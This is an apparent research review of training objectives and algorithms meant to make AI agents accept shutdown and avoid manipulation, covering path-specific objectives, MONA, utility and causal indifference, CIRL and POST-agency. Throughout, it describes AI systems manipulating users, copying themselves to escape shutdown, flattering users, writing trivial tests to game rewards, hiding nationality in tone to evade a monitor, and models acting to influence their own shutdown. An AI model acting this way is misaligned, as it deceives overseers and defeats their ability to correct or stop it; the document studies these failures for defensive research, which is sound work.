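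An error in U can remove the protection altogether. Suppose a company assumes that users are better off the longer they talk to its chatbot, and so checks the conditions with U = S instead of U = S(2L − 1). Under U = S, running is never worse than stopping, so nobody needs to ask for shutdown and every user counts as vigilant. Manipulate-obey would then meet all the conditions and seem to have an expected utility of 1/2, although its true expected utility is −1/2.

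Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm that must be given U would be unsatisfactory. They offer the definition mainly as a standard for judging methods that need less knowledge. To promote vigilance, they suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, training agents to explain what their plans would lead to, and using interpretability tools to detect lies. These methods aim to help people judge for themselves whether to stop the agent. That seems easier than writing down U, because people can often tell that they want a conversation to end without being able to say what they value in general. But the methods still have to work on the people the agent is trying to influence, and Carey and Everitt expect some of the methods to fall short of ensuring vigilance with probability one.

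One proposed way to make the agent cautious is to penalize side effects, which does not require precise knowledge of U. But attainable utility preservation, one such penalty, measures what the agent can still achieve. A bot that encrypts its user's files can decrypt them at any time, so it might incur very little penalty, even though the user would lose the files if it shut down. To encourage caution, the penalty would have to measure what the user could still do after the agent shut down.

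Whether a policy is cautious also depends on which outcome is assigned zero utility. If a patient is getting worse for reasons unrelated to an AI system, their utility after shutdown may be negative whatever the system does, and no policy would be cautious. We could avoid this by setting zero at the utility the patient would have had if the system had never been switched on. This is an inaction baseline, like those used in impact penalties, and it would have to be estimated. It would also not settle what to do about a system that people have deliberately come to depend on. If a city hands its electricity network to an AI system and dismisses the engineers, shutting the system down may be disastrous even if the system never tried to make itself indispensable.

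Carey and Everitt note that even if U were known, instructability could still help with non-obstruction, because an agent that maximises a person's current utility function may not serve them after their goals change.

Obedience is the only condition that doesn't mention U, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for a simple system, but it could be dangerous for one that runs an electricity network, and might achieve nothing if the system has passed its work on to other agents. Carey and Everitt say that ideally the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. Deciding what counts as "responsibly" requires some of the judgement about what is good for people that obedience seemed to avoid.

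## Training objectives that ignore one route of influence

Shutdown instructability is a standard for judging systems, but designers also need a way to train systems that meet it. One approach is to remove the system's incentive to influence people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this by leaving one route of influence out of the training objective. A recommender trained this way gets no reward for clicks it gains by changing users' opinions.

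### The procedure

1. Name the delicate variable, which is the one the agent should not use as a means to its goal. For the recommender, this is the user's opinion.
2. Choose a harmless default decision and work out what value the delicate variable would have had under it.
3. For each decision the agent could make, compute the utility with that value put in place of the actual one.
4. Train the agent to maximise this utility.

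If Z is the delicate variable and $\bar{d}$ the default decision, the path-specific objective is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{Z_{\bar{d}}}]$. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same nested counterfactual. The name comes from Pearl's path-specific effects, which medical researchers use to measure how much of a treatment's effect occurs through a particular causal path.

If the recommender's default is the neutral post, the opinion is held at 0 and the utility aD + 2O becomes aD.

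| | Score of neutral post | Score of political post | Post shown | Actual clicks | Does the opinion change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0 | 1 | Political | 3 | Yes |
| a = −1 | 0 | −1 | Neutral | 0 | No |

With a = −1, the agent switches to the neutral post and gives up the one click that the political post would have earned. With a = 1, the objective removes one reason for showing the political post, but the agent has another, so it still shows the post and the user's opinion changes exactly as it did before.

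Scoring posts with a default opinion deletes the arrow D → O from the graph, because that opinion doesn't depend on the post. No directed path then runs from the decision through opinion to the utility, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The arrow O → U stays, so the agent can still tailor its posts to users' existing opinions. Suppose users click only on political posts, and only if they hold the political opinion (U = D·O). The agent will show political posts to users who already hold that opinion. For other users, either kind of post scores 0, so the agent gains nothing by changing their opinion.

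The last example also shows why the default must be harmless. If the designer chose the political post as the default, the agent would score every user as already converted. Its best policy would then be to show everyone the political post, which would convert them.

When an agent makes many decisions, cutting one arrow is not enough, because the agent can also have indirect effects. For example, a post might change how often somebody visits, and frequent visits might change their opinion. Farquhar and colleagues therefore delete every arrow into the delicate variable from the agent's current and later actions, and from the other parts of the world that those actions affect.

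### An agent that doesn't push people into rivers

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes so long that it earns a reward of only 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and then takes the short way.

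The delicate variable is the person's position, and the objective holds it at its present value. While the person is on the path, the agent evaluates the short way as though the person will stay there, so barging gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person has ended up in the river for some other reason, the present value is "river" and the agent takes the short way. When the experimenters made the agent choose a random action one time in ten, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way, for an average reward of 1.43. To measure the behavior they wanted, they added a penalty of 11 for barging. With this penalty, the agent with random actions scored 0.9, the same agent without them scored 1, and the ordinary agent scored −1.

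In this small world, the designer could have trained with the penalty instead. The path-specific objective is meant for variables that nobody can write a good reward for. For instance, there may be no acceptable ranking of political opinions, or the law may forbid anyone to aim at a particular market price. The variable may also be the mechanism that delivers the reward, so an agent that tampered with it would escape any penalty for doing so.

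The objective ignores good effects on the delicate variable as well as bad ones. An agent that could pull the person out of the river would have no reason to, because the rescue would take time and the objective would treat the person's position as unchanged. An impact penalty with a suitable baseline could give the agent a reason to rescue the person.

### The stability assumption

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. For the path-specific objective to make an agent safe, the variable must also be stable, meaning that actions not intended to influence it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a variable that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives use as a mallet.

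With a = 1, opinion is not stable, since the post that users enjoy also changes their opinions. Farquhar and his co-authors give a more realistic example of this problem, in which the content that most interests a user happens to radicalise them. They hypothesise that political beliefs are fairly stable, because most people already think for themselves and are used to others trying to influence them from many directions. A single counterexample can show that a variable is unstable, but they know of no way to prove that a variable is stable.

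If a = 1 and the recommender can also show a third post, the earlier political one that is equally appealing but doesn't change opinions, both political posts score 1 under this objective. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Adding any penalty on the change in opinion, however small, would make it do so, whereas the ordinary objective needed a penalty weight above 2.

Farquhar and colleagues saw unmotivated influence in their main experiment, which used the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues. Its users become more interested in the topics they see, and more likely to return if they like what they get. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, since there is nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Population-based training uses a score to decide which learners to copy, and they changed this score to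 measure accuracy with preferences held at a default.

Across 100 runs, preferences drifted less than with the ordinary score. The recommenders were about as accurate, users' loyalty changed about as fast, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

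### Estimating what nobody observes

To compute the objective, we need to know what opinion a user would have had after a post that they did not see. For a single decision, an experiment can supply the average. Suppose 90 per cent of users hold the political opinion after the political post and 10 per cent after the neutral one. Some users then see the political post without being converted, and they give a clicks on average, compared with a + 2 for those who are converted. Weighting these by the shares that the neutral post produces gives

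0.9a + 0.1(a + 2) = a + 0.2.

The neutral post gets 0.2 clicks, so the political post leads by *a*, as it should. This calculation assumes that users who resist conversion otherwise click like everyone else. If they also dislike political posts more than others do, the estimate will be wrong.

With several decisions, even a perfect experiment is not enough. Suppose the post affects how often a user comes back, and that frequent visits produce more clicks and change opinions. We need the number of visits after the political post to count the clicks, and the number the same user would have made after the neutral post to set the opinion, but no experiment can measure both for the same user.

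In a simulator, we can replay the same user with the same random inputs and a different post, so the problem disappears. Outside one, Farquhar and colleagues suggest three approximations:

- simulate how the delicate variable would develop under a trustworthy policy, such as showing topics at random;
- use a rule for how the variable tends to develop by itself;
- hold it at its present or initial value, if we can record that and expect little change.

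In the news simulation, all three reduced drift by similar amounts, with the simulated policy slightly ahead.

The main reply to this difficulty is that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as the agent's decision cannot affect the estimate. That is right, but an inaccurate estimate can still cause harm. If users click only on political posts that match their opinion, and we overestimate how many would become political anyway, the agent will show political posts to people who would otherwise have stayed neutral and make them political.

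We also have to observe the delicate variable, which is hard when it is somebody's state of mind. A designer might use survey answers instead. The agent would then have no incentive to change the answers, but it could still gain by changing any opinions the survey missed.

*Agent Incentives* contains an early version of this approach, in which a recommender earns the clicks predicted by a frozen model of each user's original opinions. The path-specific objective generalises it. (A related idea, applied to the shutdown request instead of to opinion, gives the method called causal indifference.)

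### Cutting off later rewards

A designer may not know in advance which variables a system could exploit. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to name them by cutting every route that runs through the agent's later rewards. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward by following a plan its designers would not want, and no single step of the plan would earn that reward alone.

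In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent at step i learns to maximise its current reward plus what it can expect to earn later,

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j\right].$$

Under MONA, it learns to maximise only

$$r_i^I + r_i^A.$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its actual consequences. The agent is myopic because later rewards are not credited to earlier actions, and any foresight it learns comes from the overseer.

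Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use the same graphical criterion to compare incentives. An action still affects later states and rewards, but those rewards no longer count toward the utility for that action. No path therefore runs from the action through a later state to a utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. It does have one on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, so it still gains if it can make a human rater think well of a bad action.

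In the recommender example, suppose the post's appeal produces *a* clicks today and the user's changed opinion produces 2 more on the next visit. If each visit is a separate step and there is no approval reward, MONA scores the post at *aD*, the same as the path-specific objective. If both visits fall within one step, MONA scores the post at *aD* + 2*O*, so using MONA changes nothing.

| Objective | Post shown, a = 1 | Post shown, a = −1 |
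|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Political | Political |
| Path-specific, neutral default | Political | Neutral |
| MONA, a step for each visit | Political | Neutral |
| MONA, one step for both visits | Political | Political |

The protection therefore depends on how large each step is. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advise keeping each step safely smaller than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. They admit that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system.

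This approach also depends on the overseer. A system planning only one step ahead would not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But if an overseer tried to help by forecasting his later ratings, two more exposures at +100 each would outweigh the first at −100, and converting him would be worthwhile again. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) raises a similar objection from Richard Ngo. An AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines the rest. If the overseer expects a good book but the system plans to write propaganda, their approval rewards the first step of the bad plan.

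Lindner argues that the early steps of a reward hack tend to look odd. The overseer only has to rate an unexplained step lower than an ordinary one, and can do this without recognising the plan. This seems plausible for crude tampering but less so for influence on people, where the early steps may look like good service.

### Tests on code, loans and boxes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared MONA with another method in three settings, giving both the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether training credited earlier steps with later rewards.

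In the coding test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program. A language model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, and the reward depends on how many of them the program passes. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Ordinary training led to a higher measured reward than MONA, but worse results on tests the model had not written.

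MONA removes the reason to write trivial tests but does not by itself give a reason to write thorough ones, just as the path-specific objective left the two political posts tied. When Filan raised this, Lindner said that the rater was told to judge only correctness but probably also favoured more thorough tests, and that his team had not run the experiment without this bias. He considers the bias realistic, since a person would also find ten copies of one test strange. The agent can also cheat within the second step by writing a program that lists the expected answer to each test. A penalty on long programs discouraged this, but MONA did not.

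In the loan test, the model rewrites an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten version alone. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer and cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored roughly this. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher, so it was still using nationality, even though a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality found almost none. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom it was rewarded for rejecting, in a more doubtful tone than Welsh ones.

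To confirm this, the experimenters changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model did much worse, while the MONA model was unaffected. This intervention on the input directly tests whether a decision responds to a variable. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet it still hid the information in its tone. The result therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but not that the monitor caused the hiding.

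The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for neural networks trained in this setting. The figures for ordinary training and for MONA with exact approval come from the original team's released results, so they confirm the published contrast but are not an independent replication. The last row is the best of Heath's own runs with approval from a trained classifier.

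| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The exact approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, and no real overseer would have such a policy. With learned approval, the agent mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. His runs were also short, at 768 to 3,072 training steps compared with about a million originally, and mostly used a single random seed. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

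### Approval that depends on results

Approval has to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, because any measured result opens a new path from the action to the utility. In the loan test, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's judgement by checking what each action led to. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide, and used the reward for that decision as approval. The trained model soon learned to convey nationality through its tone again, and the frozen copy picked it up without being trained to.

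They rank ways of giving approval by how far they depend on results. The safest is to ask whether an action would help the overseer finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Asking only whether the action looks useful allows more plans, because judging a plan is easier than making one. At the other extreme, the overseer runs the whole plan in the real world and rewards the agent for how it turns out, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market falls in between, but traders who noticed the hidden code in the loan applications would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve without learning why.

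### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it does not maximise total reward. Whether it is less useful depends on how accurately the reward measures what the designers want. In the coding test, the MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs. In Go, where the reward is exactly right, MONA would probably miss some strong moves. For example, AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, so a human overseer would not have approved it.

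Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that the loss is zero if approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn. If approval instead equals the future reward that a human expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and the expert might have picked a different one.

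They also stress that myopic training offers no guarantee. A step that looks good by itself may happen to set up a reward hack, and a system may still plan ahead because of goals it learned elsewhere. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. Developers might need MONA once they no longer trust themselves to notice reward hacking, but by then they would struggle to tell from a system's measured performance whether the sacrifice was worthwhile.

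## Algorithms meant to make agents accept shutdown

A chatbot rewarded for conversation can earn more reward by preventing or ignoring shutdown requests. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), early remedies made the agent indifferent to shutdown, made it act as though shutdown could not happen, or made it unsure what people want. Carey and Everitt write the main proposals as algorithms for shutdown problems and ask when each produces a shutdown instructable policy, one that is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious.

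### Compensation for stopping

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010. The idea is to compensate the agent for shutting down, so that it gains nothing by preventing a request or provoking one. The designer supplies a reward $R^N$ for the normal task and a reward $R^S$ that encourages stopping when asked. Let π₁ be the chatbot's rule for its first decision, whether to manipulate the user, and π₂ its rule for the second, whether to keep running. For each π₁, the algorithm finds the best π₂ and sets the compensation to

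$$f(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H = 0].$$

It then chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[H R^N + (1 - H)\left(R^S + f(\pi_1)\right)\right].$$

(Carey and Everitt print $R^N$ instead of $R^S$ in the last bracket, apparently by mistake.)

If the user asks the bot to continue, it expects $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H = 1]$. If the user asks it to stop, it expects $\mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H = 0]$ plus the compensation, and the total is the same. The probability of being asked to stop therefore doesn't affect the first decision, which maximises $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H = 1]$. The compensation is fixed by the second decision, so $R^S$ still gives the bot a reason to stop.

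The compensation has to be the right amount. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that sets it to the reward the agent could still expect from continuing at the point of shutdown. Suppose a bot could get a reward of 6 by carrying on with a user who has asked it to stop, but 10 by steering the user to a topic that keeps them from asking. With a compensation of 6, the bot is willing to stop when asked, but it still prefers to steer the user away from asking. The formula above brings the total reward for stopping to 10, so the bot gains nothing by steering.

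Even the better version gives the bot no reason to prepare for a stop request. Suppose the bot gets a reward of 1 for a conversation, and another 0.1 if it first starts a copy of itself. The copy keeps talking after the bot stops, so S = 1 whatever the user asks for. Let $R^S$ be −k if anything is still running and 0 otherwise. If the bot has started a copy, it expects to lose k after a stop request, but the compensation rises by k and cancels the loss. The bot therefore scores 1.1 with a copy and 1 without, however large k is.

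The indifferent agent's formula conditions on the request to continue instead of setting it by intervention, so it doesn't quite match Carey and Everitt's description of the agent as imagining that its first decision does not influence the request. Suppose half of a shopping bot's users are in a good mood and buy something worth 1, while the rest are in a bad mood and buy nothing. If mood has no effect on requests, the bot scores 1/2. But if it annoys everyone in a bad mood until they ask it to stop, all the users who let it continue buy something, and it scores 1. The bot therefore has a reason to provoke some requests to stop.

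Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference returns a weakly shutdown instructable policy for a large enough penalty k, under four assumptions:

- any first decision that is best given a request to continue ensures vigilance;
- after any such decision, the agent can still obey;
- both requests have some chance of occurring under every policy;
- every policy is cautious.

The copying bot violates the second assumption. The first and last are themselves two of the three things that a designer wanted the algorithm to deliver. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a variant in which the agent has an incentive not to build unstoppable subagents, but this too depends on several conditions, including physical safeguards built into the agent.

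### Planning for a request set from outside

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the conditioning with interventions. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \text{do}(H = 1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \text{do}(H = 0)].$$

The agent plans for two worlds, one where somebody sets the request to "continue" and one where somebody sets it to "stop", and it cannot make either world more likely. This is a path-specific objective with the request as the delicate variable. The shopping bot scores 1/2 whether or not it annoys people, because do(H = 1) keeps every user in the conversation. The copying bot now scores 1.1 − k with a copy and 1 without, so it doesn't start a copy if k is greater than 0.1.

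The corresponding theorem assumes only that some obedient policy exists and that, for large penalties, the optimal policies ensure vigilance and are cautious. It guarantees full shutdown instructability because the intervention do(H = 0) covers shutdown requests that the user would never have made. But a designer still has to establish vigilance and caution separately.

Carey and Everitt give an example in which vigilance fails under both kinds of indifference. Suppose flattery earns the bot a small extra reward γ, and also persuades half of the users who should stop to ask it to continue. Both objectives score flattery at 1 + γ and honesty at 1, so the bot flatters. It does so purely for the extra reward, and the effect on requests is a side effect. Let a conversation be worth 1 to the half of users who benefit and −4 to the rest. Without flattery, users get 1/2 on average. With it, a quarter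 of all users wrongly continue, and the average is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. (Carey and Everitt's printed payoffs do not give their printed average, so the payoffs here are different.)

Causal indifference also gives the agent no reason to tell people what they need to know. If giving an honest warning takes time that the agent could spend earning reward, it will not give the warning.

### Deferring because of uncertainty

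Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The agent maximises the human's utility, $\mathbb{E}[U]$, but doesn't know what the human values and has to learn it from what they do. In the off-switch game of 2017, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether it may act. Let u be the value of the action to the human. The robot's three options are worth

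$$\mathbb{E}[u], \qquad 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)],$$

if the human always decides correctly. The third is never smaller than the others, and it is larger if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. The robot defers because the human knows something it does not.

The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the action is worth either 1 or −10, and the human decides wrongly one time in five. If the robot puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent, acting at once is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and deferring is worth 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52. At 1 per cent, acting is worth 0.89 and deferring only about 0.77. The robot stops deferring when it thinks the chance of harm is below 1 in 41. Below that threshold it would also disobey an explicit request to stop, because it would attribute the request to human error. If the true chance is 10 per cent and the robot believes it is 1 per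 cent, its mistake leaves the human worse off by 0.62 on average.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) is more optimistic. Thorstad argues that an agent should treat a request to stop as a credible sign that continuing could be catastrophic, especially if people can express how worried they are. In the example, a robot that took an urgent request as very strong evidence of harm would stop even if it had initially put the chance of harm at 1 per cent. He acknowledges that Sven Neth disputes the general result in a 2025 paper, *Off-switching not guaranteed*. Thorstad's argument also requires the agent to care about the catastrophe, which CIRL assumes by making the human's utility the agent's objective.

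An agent can also have the right objective but wrong beliefs about people. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, the agent must guess how its manipulation will distort what a person asks for. In a simpler version, the chatbot believes that manipulating the user reverses the user's requests, but the manipulation may have no effect. Running is worth an extra 0.1 if the chatbot has manipulated the user, say because its tricks are entertaining.

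| Policy | If manipulation reverses requests | If manipulation has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate-invert | 0.55 | −0.45 |

A bot that is more than 95 per cent sure of its first theory chooses to manipulate its users and do the opposite of what they ask. If that theory is wrong, the bot runs for exactly the users it harms. The respect-obey policy would have earned nearly as much without relying on either theory.

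Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned under certain conditions. The agent must be able to work out the human's values from its observations, control its own shutdown, and know everything else the human knows, and the human must never ask for shutdown unnecessarily. These conditions remove the uncertainty that made the agent defer. Under them, the agent knows when it should stop, so it stops at the right times whether or not the human asks. Neither this result nor the off-switch game result covers the agents in between, which know a fair amount about people but overestimate how much they know.

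### Imposing the conditions directly

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm writes their definition into the optimisation. The agent maximises any task reward, $\mathbb{E}[R]$, subject to

$$P(C = 0) = 1, \qquad P(S = 0 \mid \text{do}(H = 0)) = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

The three constraints are vigilance, obedience and caution. If any policy satisfies all three, the algorithm outputs a policy that is shutdown instructable by definition. The flattering bot, for example, violates vigilance however much reward it gets from flattery. However, running the algorithm requires computing the constraints, and two of them depend on the human's true utility.

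The requirement for certainty can also make the agent useless. Suppose the honest bot from the earlier example, whose users press the wrong key 20 per cent of the time, sees only the request. It can never run, because running when asked to continue violates vigilance and running when asked to stop is disobedient. Never running is worth 0, while obeying every request would be worth 0.3. A bot that could also observe users' values would be allowed to run when both the values and the request favour it, which is worth 0.4. A designer could instead tolerate a small rate of lapses, but then the proof that people would never have done better by stopping the agent would no longer apply.

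| Method | What it maximises | What it achieves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Task reward, given a request to continue | The agent gains nothing by making requests rarer | Starts copies that cannot be stopped; provokes requests from unpromising users |
| Causal indifference | Task reward and stopping, with each request set by intervention | The agent also stays able to obey | Flatters users and withholds warnings |
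| CIRL | The human's utility, learned from behaviour | The agent defers while people know better than it does | Wrong beliefs about people; people who make mistakes |
| Constrained optimisation | Any task reward, subject to the three conditions | Shutdown instructability, if any policy allows it | Needs the human's utility; may permit only a bot that never runs |

### Learners whose actions are overridden

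An overseer who can override an agent's actions may not need its cooperation, but the agent may learn from being overridden and start to avoid the overseer. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in 2016 and called a learning algorithm safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns.

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, differ here because of one term in their updates. After an action yields reward r and leads to state s′, Q-learning moves its estimate of the action's value towards $r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a)$. SARSA moves its estimate towards $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$, where a′ is the action actually taken next.

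Suppose a delivery robot can take a route worth 10, but half the time a supervisor on that route makes it stop, and it then gets nothing. A second route is worth 6 and has no supervisor. With no discounting, Q-learning values the first route at 10 because it calculates the value as if the best action will always follow. SARSA averages in the forced stops and values the first route at 5, so it learns to take the second. Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible algorithms include Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA. However, if the robot's log says "deliver" when the supervisor made it stop, Q-learning will also value delivering on the first route at only 5.

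In 2021, Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt extended the analysis to other algorithms and other ways of modifying actions. They found that some learners ignore the modifications, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid those that lower their reward. A developer can therefore remove the incentive by choosing the right algorithm, without changing the reward. Selection among trained learners could restore the incentive by favouring any robot that happened to learn the unsupervised route. Selection had this effect in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

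*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies only to certain algorithms, and only in the limit of learning. The guarantee also addresses a narrower problem than shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that the work behind the guarantee has no shutdown state and instead forces the agent to take a chosen action. The model doesn't cover an agent that can disable the override or has copied itself beyond the supervisor's reach.

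### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) begins with two theorems about why indifference is fragile. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one. If the long life becomes slightly better, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown, and if the short life does, the agent may try to get itself shut down. Compensation must therefore be tuned exactly. Some researchers have proposed agents that do want to shut down and work for us as a means to that end, but Thornley doubts they would be of much use.

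Both theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that any lack of preference would vanish if one option improved a little. Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

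In practice, no option guarantees when shutdown will happen. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. The agent behaves like a person who is certain that they can't affect when they will die. For example, if a system writing a legal brief could spend some effort on a script that makes late shutdown more likely, it would act as if the script had no effect on when it is shut down.

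| | Chance of late shutdown | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves shutdown alone | 35% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Runs the script | 75% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An ordinary maximiser runs the script, but an agent that ignores the probabilities declines, because the script lowers its score by 2 at either length. This holds whatever the score measures, so Thornley recommends POST as an extra safeguard in case attempts to give a system good goals, or a specific aversion to resisting shutdown, have failed.

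A traditional objection to incomplete preferences is that somebody could exploit them with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent paying for something it could have had for free. An agent might complete its preferences to avoid this. Thornley replies that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but engineers only need to be able to train a system to do it.

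### Training for neutrality

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for producing such agents. The agent faces the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices. On attempt i, if it picks a length it has already picked n times, its reward is

$$\lambda^{\,n - (i-1)/k} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here c is its score, m is the best possible score for that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first choice on the second attempt multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent that cannot remember its earlier choices does best by choosing each length with probability 1/2 and then scoring as high as it can for that length.

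They tested this on simple agents in small gridworlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and four open-weight language models. The language models trained on 2,048 prompts in which they chose when to be shut down and how well to do a task. The test then used a kind of choice that was not in the training prompts, like the one about the legal brief. A follow-up used cases where influencing shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table shows how often the models gave something up to influence shutdown. "Ordinary" means the same fine-tuning with the task score as the reward.

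| Model | Main test, ordinary | Main test, new reward | Low-gain test, ordinary | Low-gain test, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

A fully neutral model would score zero throughout. The training moved every model towards zero, but on the main test all four still gave something up to influence shutdown in about two thirds or more of their answers. The models learned the trained behaviour much better than the neutrality that should follow from it according to the theorem. On new tasks of the trained kind, their choices between lengths had a randomness of 0.65 to 0.88 bits, where 1 bit is a fair coin toss, compared with at most 0.06 bits after ordinary training.

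The reward might just make models more erratic, which would also pull a rate of 87 per cent towards 50. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* responds that noise could not push a rate below 50 per cent, yet the rates for Qwen and Granite fell below 50 on the low-gain test. The other two models stayed well above 50, so for them the argument depends on comparing the change in their answers with the change noise alone would have caused. On control questions, the trained models still influenced shutdown at least 95 per cent of the time when doing so improved their score at a given length.

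These figures replace stronger ones from an earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which reported that training two smaller models roughly halved their average probability of influencing shutdown and almost eliminated the cases where influencing it was the most likely answer. In October, Cullen and colleagues found that the order of the options had partly caused some of those results, so they reran the experiments with larger models and randomised the order.

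### What neutrality costs and what it leaves out

Thorstad argues that neutral agents would perform badly. In his gridworld, an agent can press a button to lengthen the game and reach an extra coin. A neutral agent presses it half the time. If the short game allows one coin and the long one allows 100, the neutral agent collects 50.5 coins on average while an ordinary agent collects 100, and the gap grows with the number of coins. Yet both agents count as perfectly useful on the measure that Cullen and colleagues use, because it compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the game length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

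Thornley replies that a deployed agent rarely chooses exactly how long it runs, so it would have ordinary preferences between its options and would not need to choose at random. That removes the randomness, but some loss in performance remains. In the example of the legal brief, declining the script lowers the expected score from 5.5 to 5.1, and whoever ordered the brief may have been happy for the system to run longer. Nobody has yet measured how often such losses would matter in real work.

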